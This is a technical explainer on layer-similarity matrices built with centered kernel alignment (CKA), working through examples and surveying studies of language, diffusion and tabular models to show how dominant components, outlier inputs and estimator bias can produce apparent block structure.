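# Block structure in layer-similarity matrices and its artifactual sources

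## How layer-similarity matrices are made and read

A layer-similarity matrix records how similar a neural network's internal representations are at every pair of layers. Researchers usually draw it as a heatmap with the layers along both axes, from input to output, so that the colour at (i, j) shows the similarity score between layers i and j. In many heatmaps, a run of consecutive layers forms a bright square because those layers have high scores with one another and lower scores with the layers outside the run. Such a run is called a block, and the pair of adjacent layers where one block ends and the next begins is called a boundary.

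Many papers interpret each block as a stage, meaning a run of layers that does a distinct kind of computation. This interpretation needs support beyond the block itself, because similarity scores can form a block for reasons that have little to do with how computation is divided among the layers.

### From a network to an activation matrix

A neural network passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a sequence of layers. In the simplest designs, each layer replaces the list with a new one. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the outputs of all the previous layers and the original embedding, which is the vector that encodes the input token (a word or a piece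 of one). The stream after layer 21 is therefore the stream after layer 20 plus layer 21's output. Residual networks for images (ResNets) use similar additive shortcuts, called skip connections.

To compare layers, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the network and records the activations at each layer. These form one activation matrix per layer, with one row per input and one column per dimension, or neuron. Two layers' matrices can have different numbers of columns, but their rows must refer to the same inputs in the same order.

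What counts as a row varies between studies. For image networks, a row is normally one image. For language models, *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) used the last-token activations from each of 2,048 texts. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used one summary vector per example, and other researchers average over all the tokens of a prompt. A row can also be a single token, so that one sentence supplies dozens of rows. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), the rows are the directions that push the model towards producing each word in its vocabulary, rather than inputs.

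The choice of tokens and text affects the matrix. A matrix built from every token includes the first token of each text, which often has extremely large activations, while a matrix built from last tokens normally leaves it out. When Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version, corresponding layers matched at all depths on web text, but the late layers matched much less on prompts that test instruction-following.

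### Linear CKA, step by step

The blog post *Similarity of neural network representations* (2026) lists three problems with comparing two layers by the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors. The cosine depends on the order of the neurons, so a layer and a copy with its neurons shuffled do not score 1. An average offset common to all inputs distorts every entry. The cosine also cannot meaningfully compare layers of different widths.

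Most layer-similarity matrices therefore use centered kernel alignment (CKA). The index already existed in statistics and machine learning under several names when *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied it to network layers. The paper's central idea was to compare inputs with one another within each layer before comparing the layers. For activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with $n$ rows each, linear CKA works as follows.

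1. Multiply each matrix by its own transpose to get the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each is an $n \times n$ table of dot products, whose entry for inputs $a$ and $b$ is large when the layer represents the two inputs by long vectors that point the same way.
2. Center both tables with $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which gives $HKH$ and $HLH$. This has the same effect as subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs before computing the dot products.
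3. Take the inner product of the two centered tables: multiply the entries in matching positions and add up the results.
4. Divide by the size of each table, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle_F}{\lVert HKH\rVert_F\,\lVert HLH\rVert_F}$$

The subscript $F$ (for Frobenius) means that the formula treats each table as one long list of numbers, so the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables. Many papers write the numerator as HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which differs only by a constant factor that cancels in the division.

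A case small enough to compute by hand has four photos and two layers of two neurons each.

| Photo | Layer A | Layer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| dog | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| car | (4, 6) | (4, 4) |
| truck | (4, 4) | (4, 6) |

In both layers the first neuron separates the animals from the vehicles. The second neurons disagree: layer A's groups the cat with the car, and layer B's groups the cat with the truck. Every neuron averages 5, so centering turns each 6 into 1 and each 4 into −1. The centered Gram matrices are

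$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&-2&0\\0&2&0&-2\\-2&0&2&0\\0&-2&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the four diagonal positions are nonzero in both tables, so the inner product is 4 × (2 × 2) = 16. Each table has eight entries of size 2, so its length is √32. The score is therefore 16/(√32 × √32) = 0.5, which fits two layers that share one of two equally strong distinctions. Without centering, the same activations would score 0.98, almost entirely because of the shared offset of 5.

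### What changes the score and what does not

Rotating a layer's activation space doesn't change the dot products between inputs, so it doesn't change CKA. Reordering the neurons counts as a rotation here. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number also has no effect, because the normalization cancels it. It is sensible for a similarity measure to be unaffected by these changes. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that rotating a transformer's residual stream, along with all the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour.

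Stretching a single direction, however, can change the score. If the first neuron's centered values were three times as large in both layers of the example, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.99, even though the second neurons would differ exactly as before. A single input can also raise the score. Multiplying only the cat photo's original centered activations by ten in both layers, then centering again, gives a score of 0.98.

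Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to scale. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change, including stretching, gives the same result for any representation with at least as many neurons as inputs. They also observed that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large-scale directions, which suggested that scale carries information.

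In their main test, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting points and checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method, between 1.4% and 15.1%. In transformers this advantage mostly disappeared. Linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 95.6% depending on where in the layer the activations came from, and older methods sometimes did better. The test measures how well a method matches layers across networks, so it doesn't show whether two layers of one network with a high similarity score perform the same function.

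Principal components make the role of scale precise. Picture the inputs as a cloud of points in a space with one axis per neuron. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, the second is the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A component's share of variance is the fraction of the total spread that lies along it. In these terms, as Kornblith and colleagues showed, linear CKA for centered activations is

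$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} p_i\, q_j\, (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i p_i^2\right)\left(\sum_j q_j^2\right)}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of variance of component $i$ in layer $X$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ lists where each input falls along that component, rescaled to length 1. For layer $Y$, $q_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_j$ have the same meaning. The formula measures how well each component of one layer agrees with each component of the other, and weights each pair by the variance of its components. In the photo example, the two components of each layer start with half the variance each. Tripling the first neuron raises its share to 90% and the score to 0.99. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) explain in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* that as the first component's share approaches 1 in both layers, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two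 first components, and the other components stop affecting the score.

### Bands, checkerboards and blocks

Three patterns recur in the heatmaps. With invented scores for a network of four layers, they look like this:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&.8&.6&.4\\.8&1&.8&.6\\.6&.8&1&.8\\.4&.6&.8&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{band}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&.3&.9&.3\\.3&1&.3&.9\\.9&.3&1&.3\\.3&.9&.3&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{checkerboard}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&.9&.3&.3\\.9&1&.3&.3\\.3&.3&1&.9\\.3&.3&.9&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{blocks}}$$

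In a band, similarity fades steadily with distance from the diagonal, as one would expect if representations change a little at every layer and no layer is special. A related diagonal appears when researchers compare different models. For every pairing of 24 language models, Wolfram and Schein measured how often two layers agree on each text's ten nearest neighbours. Layers at proportionally similar depths agreed most. The patterns can also mix, as in their comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B, where the late layers were all fairly similar to one another and so the diagonal blurred.

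A checkerboard usually reflects the architecture. In a ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that activations recorded just after a skip connection rejoins the main path resemble one another, but not activations from inside the bypassed layers. Their transformers produced a checkerboard because attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward sublayers, which process each token separately, and the output of each type resembled other outputs of the same type. Studies that record the residual stream only at the end of each full layer would not normally show this alternation, because they sample once per pair of sublayers.

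In the same ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues also found that layers working at the same image resolution were more similar to each other than to layers at other resolutions. This pattern became visible when they plotted the layers after residual connections separately from the layers inside the residual blocks. When a boundary appears in an image network's similarity matrix, it is worth checking whether the architecture changes there.

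Blocks are bright squares in the matrix. Nguyen and colleagues used the term "block structure" for a large contiguous range of highly similar layers in wide or deep image networks. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a paper on speeding up text generation, measures boundaries numerically. It treats each row of the matrix as a vector, calculates the distance between successive rows, and interprets large peaks as "compartment boundaries". The distance is 0.4 at every step for the invented band above, and 0.14, then 1.30, then 0.14 for the invented blocks. The peak locates the change reliably enough, but it would be just as high if the change came from a few inputs whose activations suddenly grew.

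The way a matrix is plotted can also make the edges of its blocks look sharper. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the transitions between blocks are more gradual in some models, and that plotting only a subset of the layers exaggerates their sharpness.

### One job, or something else in common?

Researchers have interpreted the same kind of square in nearly opposite ways, and the heatmap alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right. *CAST* (2025), a study of transformer layers, found three blocks and took the boundaries as confirmation that the phases are "fundamentally different computational operations". On this reading, the layers in a block work on a shared task. Nguyen (2021), in a plain-language account of the image-network work, suggested instead that the layers inside a block may be doing little to refine the representation.

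Researchers use these matrices to decide which layers to examine. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) used such geometric diagnostics to help choose a band of middle layers, then searched only that band for the concepts a model represents.

So does a block show layers doing one job, or something else that they share? Apart from the architecture and the plotting choices, there are five main suspects:

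- A dominant component, meaning a first principal component with a large share of the variance, can persist through many layers and hold their scores near 1 whatever the smaller components do.
- A few outlier inputs can create that component: Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced blocks in image networks to a small group of images with very large activations, which they called dominant datapoints.
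- In language models a handful of tokens, most often the first in the text, can play the same part through massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions.
- Because the residual stream accumulates, later layers inherit the sum of the earlier ones, and if that sum has grown large, each new layer's contribution barely alters the score.
- With few inputs relative to the number of dimensions, the standard CKA estimate comes out too high even for unrelated layers; in the photo example, 0.5 is the lowest score that any two layers with two equally strong components could have received from four inputs.

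## Language-model heatmaps that have been read as stages

Researchers have repeatedly found blocks, often three, using different language models, inputs and versions of CKA. This recurrence is the best observational argument for stages. It also agrees with earlier work, recounted in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), that divided a transformer's depth into stages that rely on different mechanisms.

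### A short beginning, a long middle and a short end

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) applied CKA to Pythia, a family of language models of increasing size. They ran 1,024-token sequences from the Pile, a large text collection, through each model and recorded the residual stream after every layer, with one row per token. They computed a similarity matrix for each sequence, using an estimator that corrects for small samples, and averaged the matrices from 1,000 sequences. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the first three layers formed a block, the last layer stood apart, and the layers between formed one large block.

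Brown and colleagues also found blocks when they compared the layers of one model with those of another, and the early layers of different models had high similarity scores. They thought this might reflect a shared task, "detokenization", in which early layers join pieces of text such as "birthday" and "party" into more useful units. The cross-model match is better evidence for stages than a single heatmap because an accident of one model's training would be unlikely to recur in another, but an artifact common to all such transformers would recur.

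The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model is an exception to this pattern. Its early block has two layers instead of three, and its middle layers have low similarity to those of every other Pythia model in the comparison with at least a billion parameters. Yet performance across the family improves fairly steadily with size, so its unusual heatmap doesn't correspond to an obvious failure. Brown and colleagues noticed that this model has unusually narrow attention heads (80 dimensions, against 128 or 256 in the models it was compared with), but they did not test whether that is the cause. If blocks are stages, either this model divides its computation differently and still performs about as well as expected, or CKA is measuring something that matters little to performance.

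*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows a similar three-part pattern, using vocabulary directions rather than tokens of text as the rows. The early block covers roughly the first third of the model, followed by a long middle block and a small final one. Anthropic's researchers call these regions "sensory", "workspace" and "motor". Four other statistics also support this division because they change at about the same depths. They include how well the directions predict the next token and how long the same concept remains top-ranked from one token to the next. However, all four depend on the same set of directions.

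In a further experiment, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, where the middle block begins, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This is the strongest evidence in any of these studies that a boundary coincides with a change in how the model treats its input, though it supports the boundary more than the early block itself. The paper also reports that the early layers' vocabulary directions occupy only a small subspace, so a dominant component could be keeping the similarity scores there high.

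The depth of the first boundary varies a lot between models. Gong, Huang and Wang computed the same kind of matrix for smaller open models and found that Llama-3.1-8B had largely completed its first transition by layer 4 of 32. In two Qwen models the diagnostics fluctuated from layer to layer, so the researchers placed the boundaries using sustained trends across CKA and several other measurements. Even when models share a three-part shape, then, people can disagree about which layers belong to each part.

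*CAST* makes the boldest claim from a three-block heatmap. The study used Wikipedia text and four models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Each row was a token, and the researchers took the activations after layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's vector. Their CKA also used a different kernel. Instead of dot products, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel fills each layer's table with

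$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = e^{-\gamma \lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2},$$

which equals 1 for identical tokens and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The median distance between tokens sets $\gamma$. The paper names the three blocks feature extraction, compression and specialization. The text doesn't specify which of the four models the heatmap shows.

The names come partly from a second measurement. For each layer, the researchers estimated the linear map that best turns its input into its output, and counted the directions that map uses appreciably. In GPT-2 the count was between 683 and 740 for the first three layers, dropped to 323 at the fourth, and then climbed over the remaining eight layers to 756. The drop is decent support for a first boundary, but the climb has no comparable jump, so it gives little reason to put a second boundary in any particular place. RoBERTa shows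 no such compression.

The heatmap and the direction counts also agree less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The heatmap uses an RBF kernel and contains a block called "compression." But when the researchers repeated the direction count with features that approximate that kernel, the counts stayed high throughout and the compression phase largely vanished.

### Sharp drops between neighbouring layers

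The clearest boundary comes from a 12-layer masked diffusion language model (MDLM), which starts with a fully masked sequence and fills in its tokens over several passes. In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling*, Miele, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran held-out web text through the model at five levels of masking, recorded the residual stream with one row per token, computed ordinary linear CKA, and averaged the five matrices.

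| Layers compared | CKA |
| --- | --- |
| Within layers 1–5, average | 0.808 |
| Within layers 6–12, average | 0.998 |
| Between the two groups, average | 0.060 |
| Layer 4 with layer 5 | 0.938 |
| Layer 5 with layer 6 | 0.162 |

The strongest boundary fell between layers 5 and 6 at all five masking levels, which is convincing evidence of a change there even without a statistical test. Miele and colleagues concluded that the later layers are highly redundant and already behave like repeated refinement of one representation. They used this to justify a smaller model that keeps layers 1 and 12 separate but replaces the middle layers with a single shared block, initialized from layer 6 and run repeatedly.

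Their training comparison doesn't settle whether that interpretation is right. The model that used less compute started with a lower loss when they initialized it from the pretrained layers than when they did not, and the two losses later became similar. A comparison with different pretrained layers would have been more informative about the heatmap.

The 0.998 is also suspiciously high, because a single dominant component could produce it. By the component formula for linear CKA, two layers that share a first component with 96% of the variance in each will score at least 0.998, even if everything else in them is unrelated. Seven layers could therefore do a good deal of distinct work in the remaining 4% and still appear as a block. The CKA analysis does not report how the MDLM's variance is distributed, so it cannot show whether this happened.

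*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports a still lower score between neighbouring layers, 0.038 for layers 16 and 17. Each row represented one of 8,192 whole problems. To make a row, the researchers divided the activations over the model's answer into eight segments, averaged within each segment, and joined the averages into one long vector. They took the transition after layer 16 as a reason to build their representation from layers 16, 24 and 32.

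The scores among layers 16, 24 and 32 fit poorly with a simple sequence of stages. Layer 16 scores 0.124 with layer 24 but 0.543 with layer 32, so it is much more similar to the more distant layer. Converted from cosines to angles, the scores are about 83° between layers 16 and 24, 57° between 16 and 32, and 33° between 24 and 32, which places layer 32 almost directly between the other two. One possible explanation is that a strong component enters after layer 16 and later weakens, making the earlier structure visible again. A model that returned to an earlier kind of processing might also produce these scores.

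Sharp boundaries aren't universal in masked diffusion models either. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than the MDLM, computed linear CKA between layers at several points in the generation process and averaged the results. Its heatmap looks more like a strong diagonal band than two blocks, with similarity higher between nearby layers than distant ones. The two models differ in size, training and test inputs, so the contrast doesn't identify what creates the MDLM's boundary, but it does show that masked diffusion alone isn't enough to create one.

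### How researchers locate a boundary

Many papers locate boundaries by eye, which works well for a matrix like the MDLM's but poorly for one whose blocks fade into each other. Miele and colleagues also plotted the similarity between each layer and the next and looked for the lowest point. This method is easy to reproduce, but it uses only one number per boundary, so a single unusual layer can produce a drop on either side.

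The transition score in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, the distance between successive rows, draws on the whole layer-similarity matrix $M$:

$$\delta_\ell = \lVert M_{\ell+1,:} - M_{\ell,:}\rVert_2$$

Suppose a network has two blocks of two layers, with a fifth layer halfway between them:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1&.9&.6&.3&.3\\.9&1&.6&.3&.3\\.6&.6&1&.6&.6\\.3&.3&.6&1&.9\\.3&.3&.6&.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

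Subtracting the second row from the third gives (−0.3, −0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The squares add up to 0.59, and the square root, 0.77, is the score for the step from layer 2 to layer 3. The scores for all four steps are 0.14, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.14. A researcher has to decide whether the two equal peaks enclose a one-layer stage or mark a gradual passage between two blocks.

Leaving the middle layer out of the plot produces a clean two-block matrix with a single peak of 1.30, although the network has not changed. Plotting only some of a model's layers can therefore make a gradual transition look abrupt.

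Another option is clustering, in which an algorithm merges neighbouring layers with high average similarity until it reaches a chosen number of groups. But it returns that number of groups whether or not the matrix contains any blocks. For example, if similarity in a four-layer band falls from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4 with the distance between layers, splitting the band in the middle gives an average of 0.8 within the groups and 0.6 between them, even though similarity fades at the same rate everywhere. So a higher average within groups than between them is weak evidence for a boundary. The MDLM's much larger gap, between 0.998 and 0.060, is stronger evidence.

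The quality of a transition score also depends on the matrix used to compute it. *Surfing the Activation Wave* analysed Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with 200 chat samples. The researchers kept the 30% of tokens at which the model was least certain what came next, cut the remaining sequence into runs of 32 tokens, and averaged each position across all runs and samples. This left each layer with only 32 rows, one for each position, and thousands of columns.

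This is a poor setting for ordinary CKA. With 32 rows, two layers of independent noise spread evenly over a few thousand dimensions would score about 0.99. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the inflation should be smaller, but it is still present. The averaging may also cause a problem, because any sample's opening token that passes the filter goes into the first row. If opening tokens have extreme activations, that row could be far from the other 31 and determine much of the score.

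With this method, Qwen3-4B showed several transitions and two large compartments in the middle, while Llama-3.1-8B was similar throughout except at its first and last layers. The researchers wanted to choose layers that would help a small draft model predict the large model's next tokens. They tested one rule based on how widely the activations spread over different directions, and a second that also used the CKA transitions. With three layers chosen for Qwen3-4B, the first rule did better on average in all four test settings, for example with 4.29 accepted tokens per step against 4.24. The differences are small, but adding the transitions did not help here, which is a little disappointing if they mark the points where the model starts a different kind of work.

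### When CKA and cosine similarity disagree

Tabular foundation models are transformers that predict a missing column in a table from labelled example rows. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied one of these models, TabPFN-3, on 272 classification datasets. Each row of their activation matrices held the activations for one table row whose label the model had to predict. Their heatmap compares each pair of layers using linear CKA above the diagonal and, below it, the average cosine between the same table row's vectors at the two layers.

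They found that the representation moves away from its starting point in the early layers, stays highly similar across a block of middle layers, and changes quickly again near the output. They place the boundaries at layers 9 and 17. The paper says these are convenient reference points chosen from the overall trend in another measurement, so they shouldn't be read as boundaries found in the similarity matrix.

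That other measurement is effective dimensionality, the number of principal components needed to reach 90% of the variance. It rises by about 11 components on average through the early layers and stays high in the middle. This makes the middle block more convincing than most, because a single component carrying nearly all the variance would keep this dimensionality low. A weaker version of the problem is still possible, with one component holding perhaps 70% of the variance and a dozen small ones the rest.

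Average cosine similarity is another partial check. It weights every input equally regardless of vector length, so a few inputs with very large vectors can't produce a block by themselves, but offsets common to all inputs still distort it. CKA and cosine similarity can also disagree when neither is distorted by an artifact. For example, if a layer rotated all its input vectors by 90° in the same plane, CKA would be 1 and the average cosine would be 0.

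In TabICL and TabICLv2, CKA stays high across broad ranges of layers, while cosine similarity falls more strongly with distance between layers. Whether TabICL has one long stage or a steady progression therefore depends on whether rotating the representation counts as a change. A rotation might matter a great deal for later layers that use particular directions. TabPFN-v2 and TabPFN-2.5 show more distinct blocks, especially in CKA.

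The late reorganization in TabPFN-3 changes the geometry of the activations substantially, with little change in the class information that classifiers can read from them. Across 72 datasets, effective dimensionality fell by about 10.5 components between the late reference layer and the output. The accuracy of small classifiers trained on the activations rose by only 0.45 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. The final layers may still be rearranging class information for the model's own output mechanism, a change these classifiers would not detect.

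### Which alternative explanations the studies tested

The table covers tests of the heatmaps themselves, along with companion measurements that bear on them.

| Study | Dominant component | Outlier tokens or inputs | Estimator bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brown and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with an unbiased estimator |
| *CAST* | No | No, though the RBF kernel limits the effect of distant tokens | No |
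| Miele and colleagues | No | No | No |
| *Surfing the Activation Wave* | No | No; its filter removes predictable tokens | No |
| *When Does Depth Help?* | Partly, through effective dimensionality | Partly, through cosine similarity | No |

Several of these papers contain careful checks, but of other quantities. *CAST* resampled its data 20 times to put confidence intervals on its direction counts and related statistics, but not on the CKA matrix. *When Does Depth Help?* randomized the weights of TabPFN-3 and found that the rise and fall in effective dimensionality disappeared on all four datasets tested, which is good evidence that training produces this trajectory. The paper doesn't report the randomized model's heatmap, so some of the blocks might survive randomization. *Surfing the Activation Wave* compared its boundaries with and without the token filter, which tests sensitivity to the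 choice of tokens but doesn't isolate those with extreme activations.

Brown and colleagues handled estimator bias best, and the blocks they found in Pythia are unlikely to result from having too few tokens. However, their correction does not address dominant components, and they kept the opening token of every sequence in their matrices. They also note that CKA compares distributions of features and does not detect how useful those features are for a task.

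Averaging over 1,000 sequences, five masking levels or 272 datasets makes it unlikely that these blocks are flukes of one sample. But if the opening token of every text creates a dominant component at the same layer, the resulting block will be just as reproducible as one produced by a real stage. Removing the suspected component or token and recomputing the matrix might distinguish the two, but adding more text of the same kind won't.

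## How one dominant direction or outlier creates blocks and boundaries

If a single component holds much of the variance in two layers, their CKA score can be high even when they have little else in common. If only one of the layers has that component, the score can be low even when everything else matches. Both effects follow from the formula that expresses linear CKA in terms of principal components.

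### Deriving the component formula

Take a centered activation matrix $X$ with one row per input. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple pieces, writes it as

$$X = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{v}_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^\top$$

Each piece is one principal component. The vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ is its direction in activation space, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the rescaled list of input positions from before, and $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the component's variance. The $\mathbf{a}_i$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $\mathbf{v}_i$.

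Multiplying $X$ by its transpose makes the directions cancel, because $\mathbf{a}_i \cdot \mathbf{a}_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise:

$$K = XX^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top = T_X \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

Here $T_X$ is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$, and $p_i$ is component $i$'s share of that sum. Similarly, the second layer's Gram matrix is $L = T_Y \sum_j q_j\,\mathbf{w}_j\mathbf{w}_j^\top$.

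The numerator of CKA is the inner product of $K$ and $L$. For a single pair of components this is

$$\langle \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top, \mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top\rangle_F = \sum_{k,l} v_k v_l w_k w_l = (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w})^2,$$

the squared overlap of the two lists. It is 1 if the components place the inputs identically (apart from a flip of sign) and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Adding up all the pairs and dividing by the sizes of $K$ and $L$ cancels the totals and gives the formula that Kornblith and colleagues derived. It can also take this form:

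$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \sqrt{R_X R_Y}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)^2, \qquad R_X = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$R_X$ is the participation ratio, which estimates how many components effectively share the variance. It equals 1 when one component has all the variance and reaches its maximum, the rank of the matrix, when all the components have equal shares (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024, *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*).

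When the first components hold nearly all the variance, only their overlap matters in this formula, because $p_1 q_1$ and both participation ratios approach 1 and every other product approaches 0. The directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ do not appear in the formula, so two layers can share a dominant component even if it lies along different neurons in each, as long as the inputs are positioned along it in the same way.

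### One component, a block and its edges

A component doesn't need anything like 100% of the variance to control the score. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that two layers share one component, which has a share $s$ of the variance in each. The rest of each layer's variance is spread evenly over 50 components that have no overlap with the other layer's. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + (1-s)^2/50}$$

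Now suppose the opposite. Two layers have the same 50 equal components, but one layer also has an extra component with share $s$, which the other lacks. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1-s}{\sqrt{50s^2 + (1-s)^2}}$$

| Share $s$ of the one component | Score if the layers share only that component | Score if they share everything except that component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
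| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.9998 | 0.016 |

When the large component holds a 0.2 share of the variance, layers that have only that component in common, and are 80% unrelated, score higher than layers that differ only in that component. This is because the formula squares each component's share. The large component has 12.5 times the variance of each small one (0.2 against 0.016), but about 156 times the weight.

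The result also depends on how many components the remaining variance is spread across. With $s$ still at 0.2, the layers that share only one component would score 0.24 if each had 5 other components, and 0.97 if each had 500. It is therefore particularly easy for one moderately large component to dominate a wide layer with many small components.

A single component can produce a block and both of its edges. In a five-layer network, for example, a component with 90% of the variance might be present in layers 2 to 4 and absent from layers 1 and 5. The two matrices below differ only in what happens to the small components.

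$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&.02&.02&.02&1\\.02&1&1&1&.02\\.02&1&1&1&.02\\.02&1&1&1&.02\\1&.02&.02&.02&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{small components never change}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{small components change completely at every layer}}$$

Both heatmaps have a short beginning, a long middle and a short end, like several published language-model heatmaps. But in the first network 50 components pass through all five layers unchanged, while in the second all 50 change from each layer to the next. The only visible difference is in the corners, where the first and last layers match in one heatmap but not in the other.

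This mechanism could explain the sharp boundary in the masked diffusion model that Miele and colleagues studied, as well as the high scores after it. In the invented setting, if a component with 70% of the variance appeared at layer 6, the score across the boundary would be 0.06, as low as the average they measured, even with the 50 small components unchanged.

### The same effect in recorded data

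Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested the squared weighting on recordings of neurons from five experiments with nonhuman primates. They replaced one principal component at a time with random noise of the same variance, then compared the altered data with the original. They had derived that the score should be roughly

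$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{p_k^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

when the noise replaces component $k$, and the measured scores matched this well. For comparison, they computed normalized Bures similarity, a related measure that adds up variances without squaring them. It fell in proportion to the component's variance, to about $1-p_k$. In a layer with one component at 20% and fifty at 1.6%, replacing the large one would leave a Bures similarity of 0.80 but a CKA of only 0.24.

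*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) deleted the first component instead of replacing it, and CKA between the altered and original representations fell to 0.27. For a single representation, the formula gives this score as $\sqrt{1 - p_1^2/\sum_i p_i^2}$, so 0.27 means that the first component supplied about 93% of the sum of squared variance shares. A first component with only a third of the variance would be enough for this if 50 equal components made up the rest.

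### Moving a group of inputs

A dominant component often has a simple origin: some of the inputs sit far away from the others. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out exactly what this does to the score. They took a centered set of representations $X$, left a subset $S$ where it was, and moved all the other points by a distance $c$ in one direction $\vec{v}$ of length 1. They then compared the original set with the altered copy $X_{S,\vec{v},c}$. Their Theorem 1 gives the score that linear CKA approaches as the distance grows:

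$$\lim_{c\to\infty} \mathrm{CKA}(X, X_{S,\vec{v},c}) = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]}\cdot\sqrt{R_X}$$

- $\rho$ is the fraction of the points that stay in place. The theorem takes it to be at most one half, and a corollary extends the result to larger fractions.
- $\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the average of those points.
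- $\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}[\lVert x\rVert^2]$ is the average squared length of all the points, which equals the total variance because the data are centered.
- $R_X$ is the participation ratio of the original set.

The component formula makes the theorem easier to understand. When $c$ is very large, nearly all the variance in the altered copy lies along one component, which has one value for every point in $S$ and another for every other point. CKA then measures the share of the original variance that separates the two groups' averages. This share is the product of the theorem's first two factors. The last factor is the normalization, with $R_Y$ equal to 1. The limit doesn't depend on $\vec{v}$, the direction in which the points move.

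Davari and colleagues tested this with 10,000 points drawn from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an identical cube beside it, with the centers 1.1 units apart. Moving the second cube left every distance within each cube unchanged, but linear CKA soon fell below 0.2. The theorem predicts a limit of about 0.11 here, which is the product of the gap's share of the original variance (only 0.36%) and the square root of the participation ratio (about 31).

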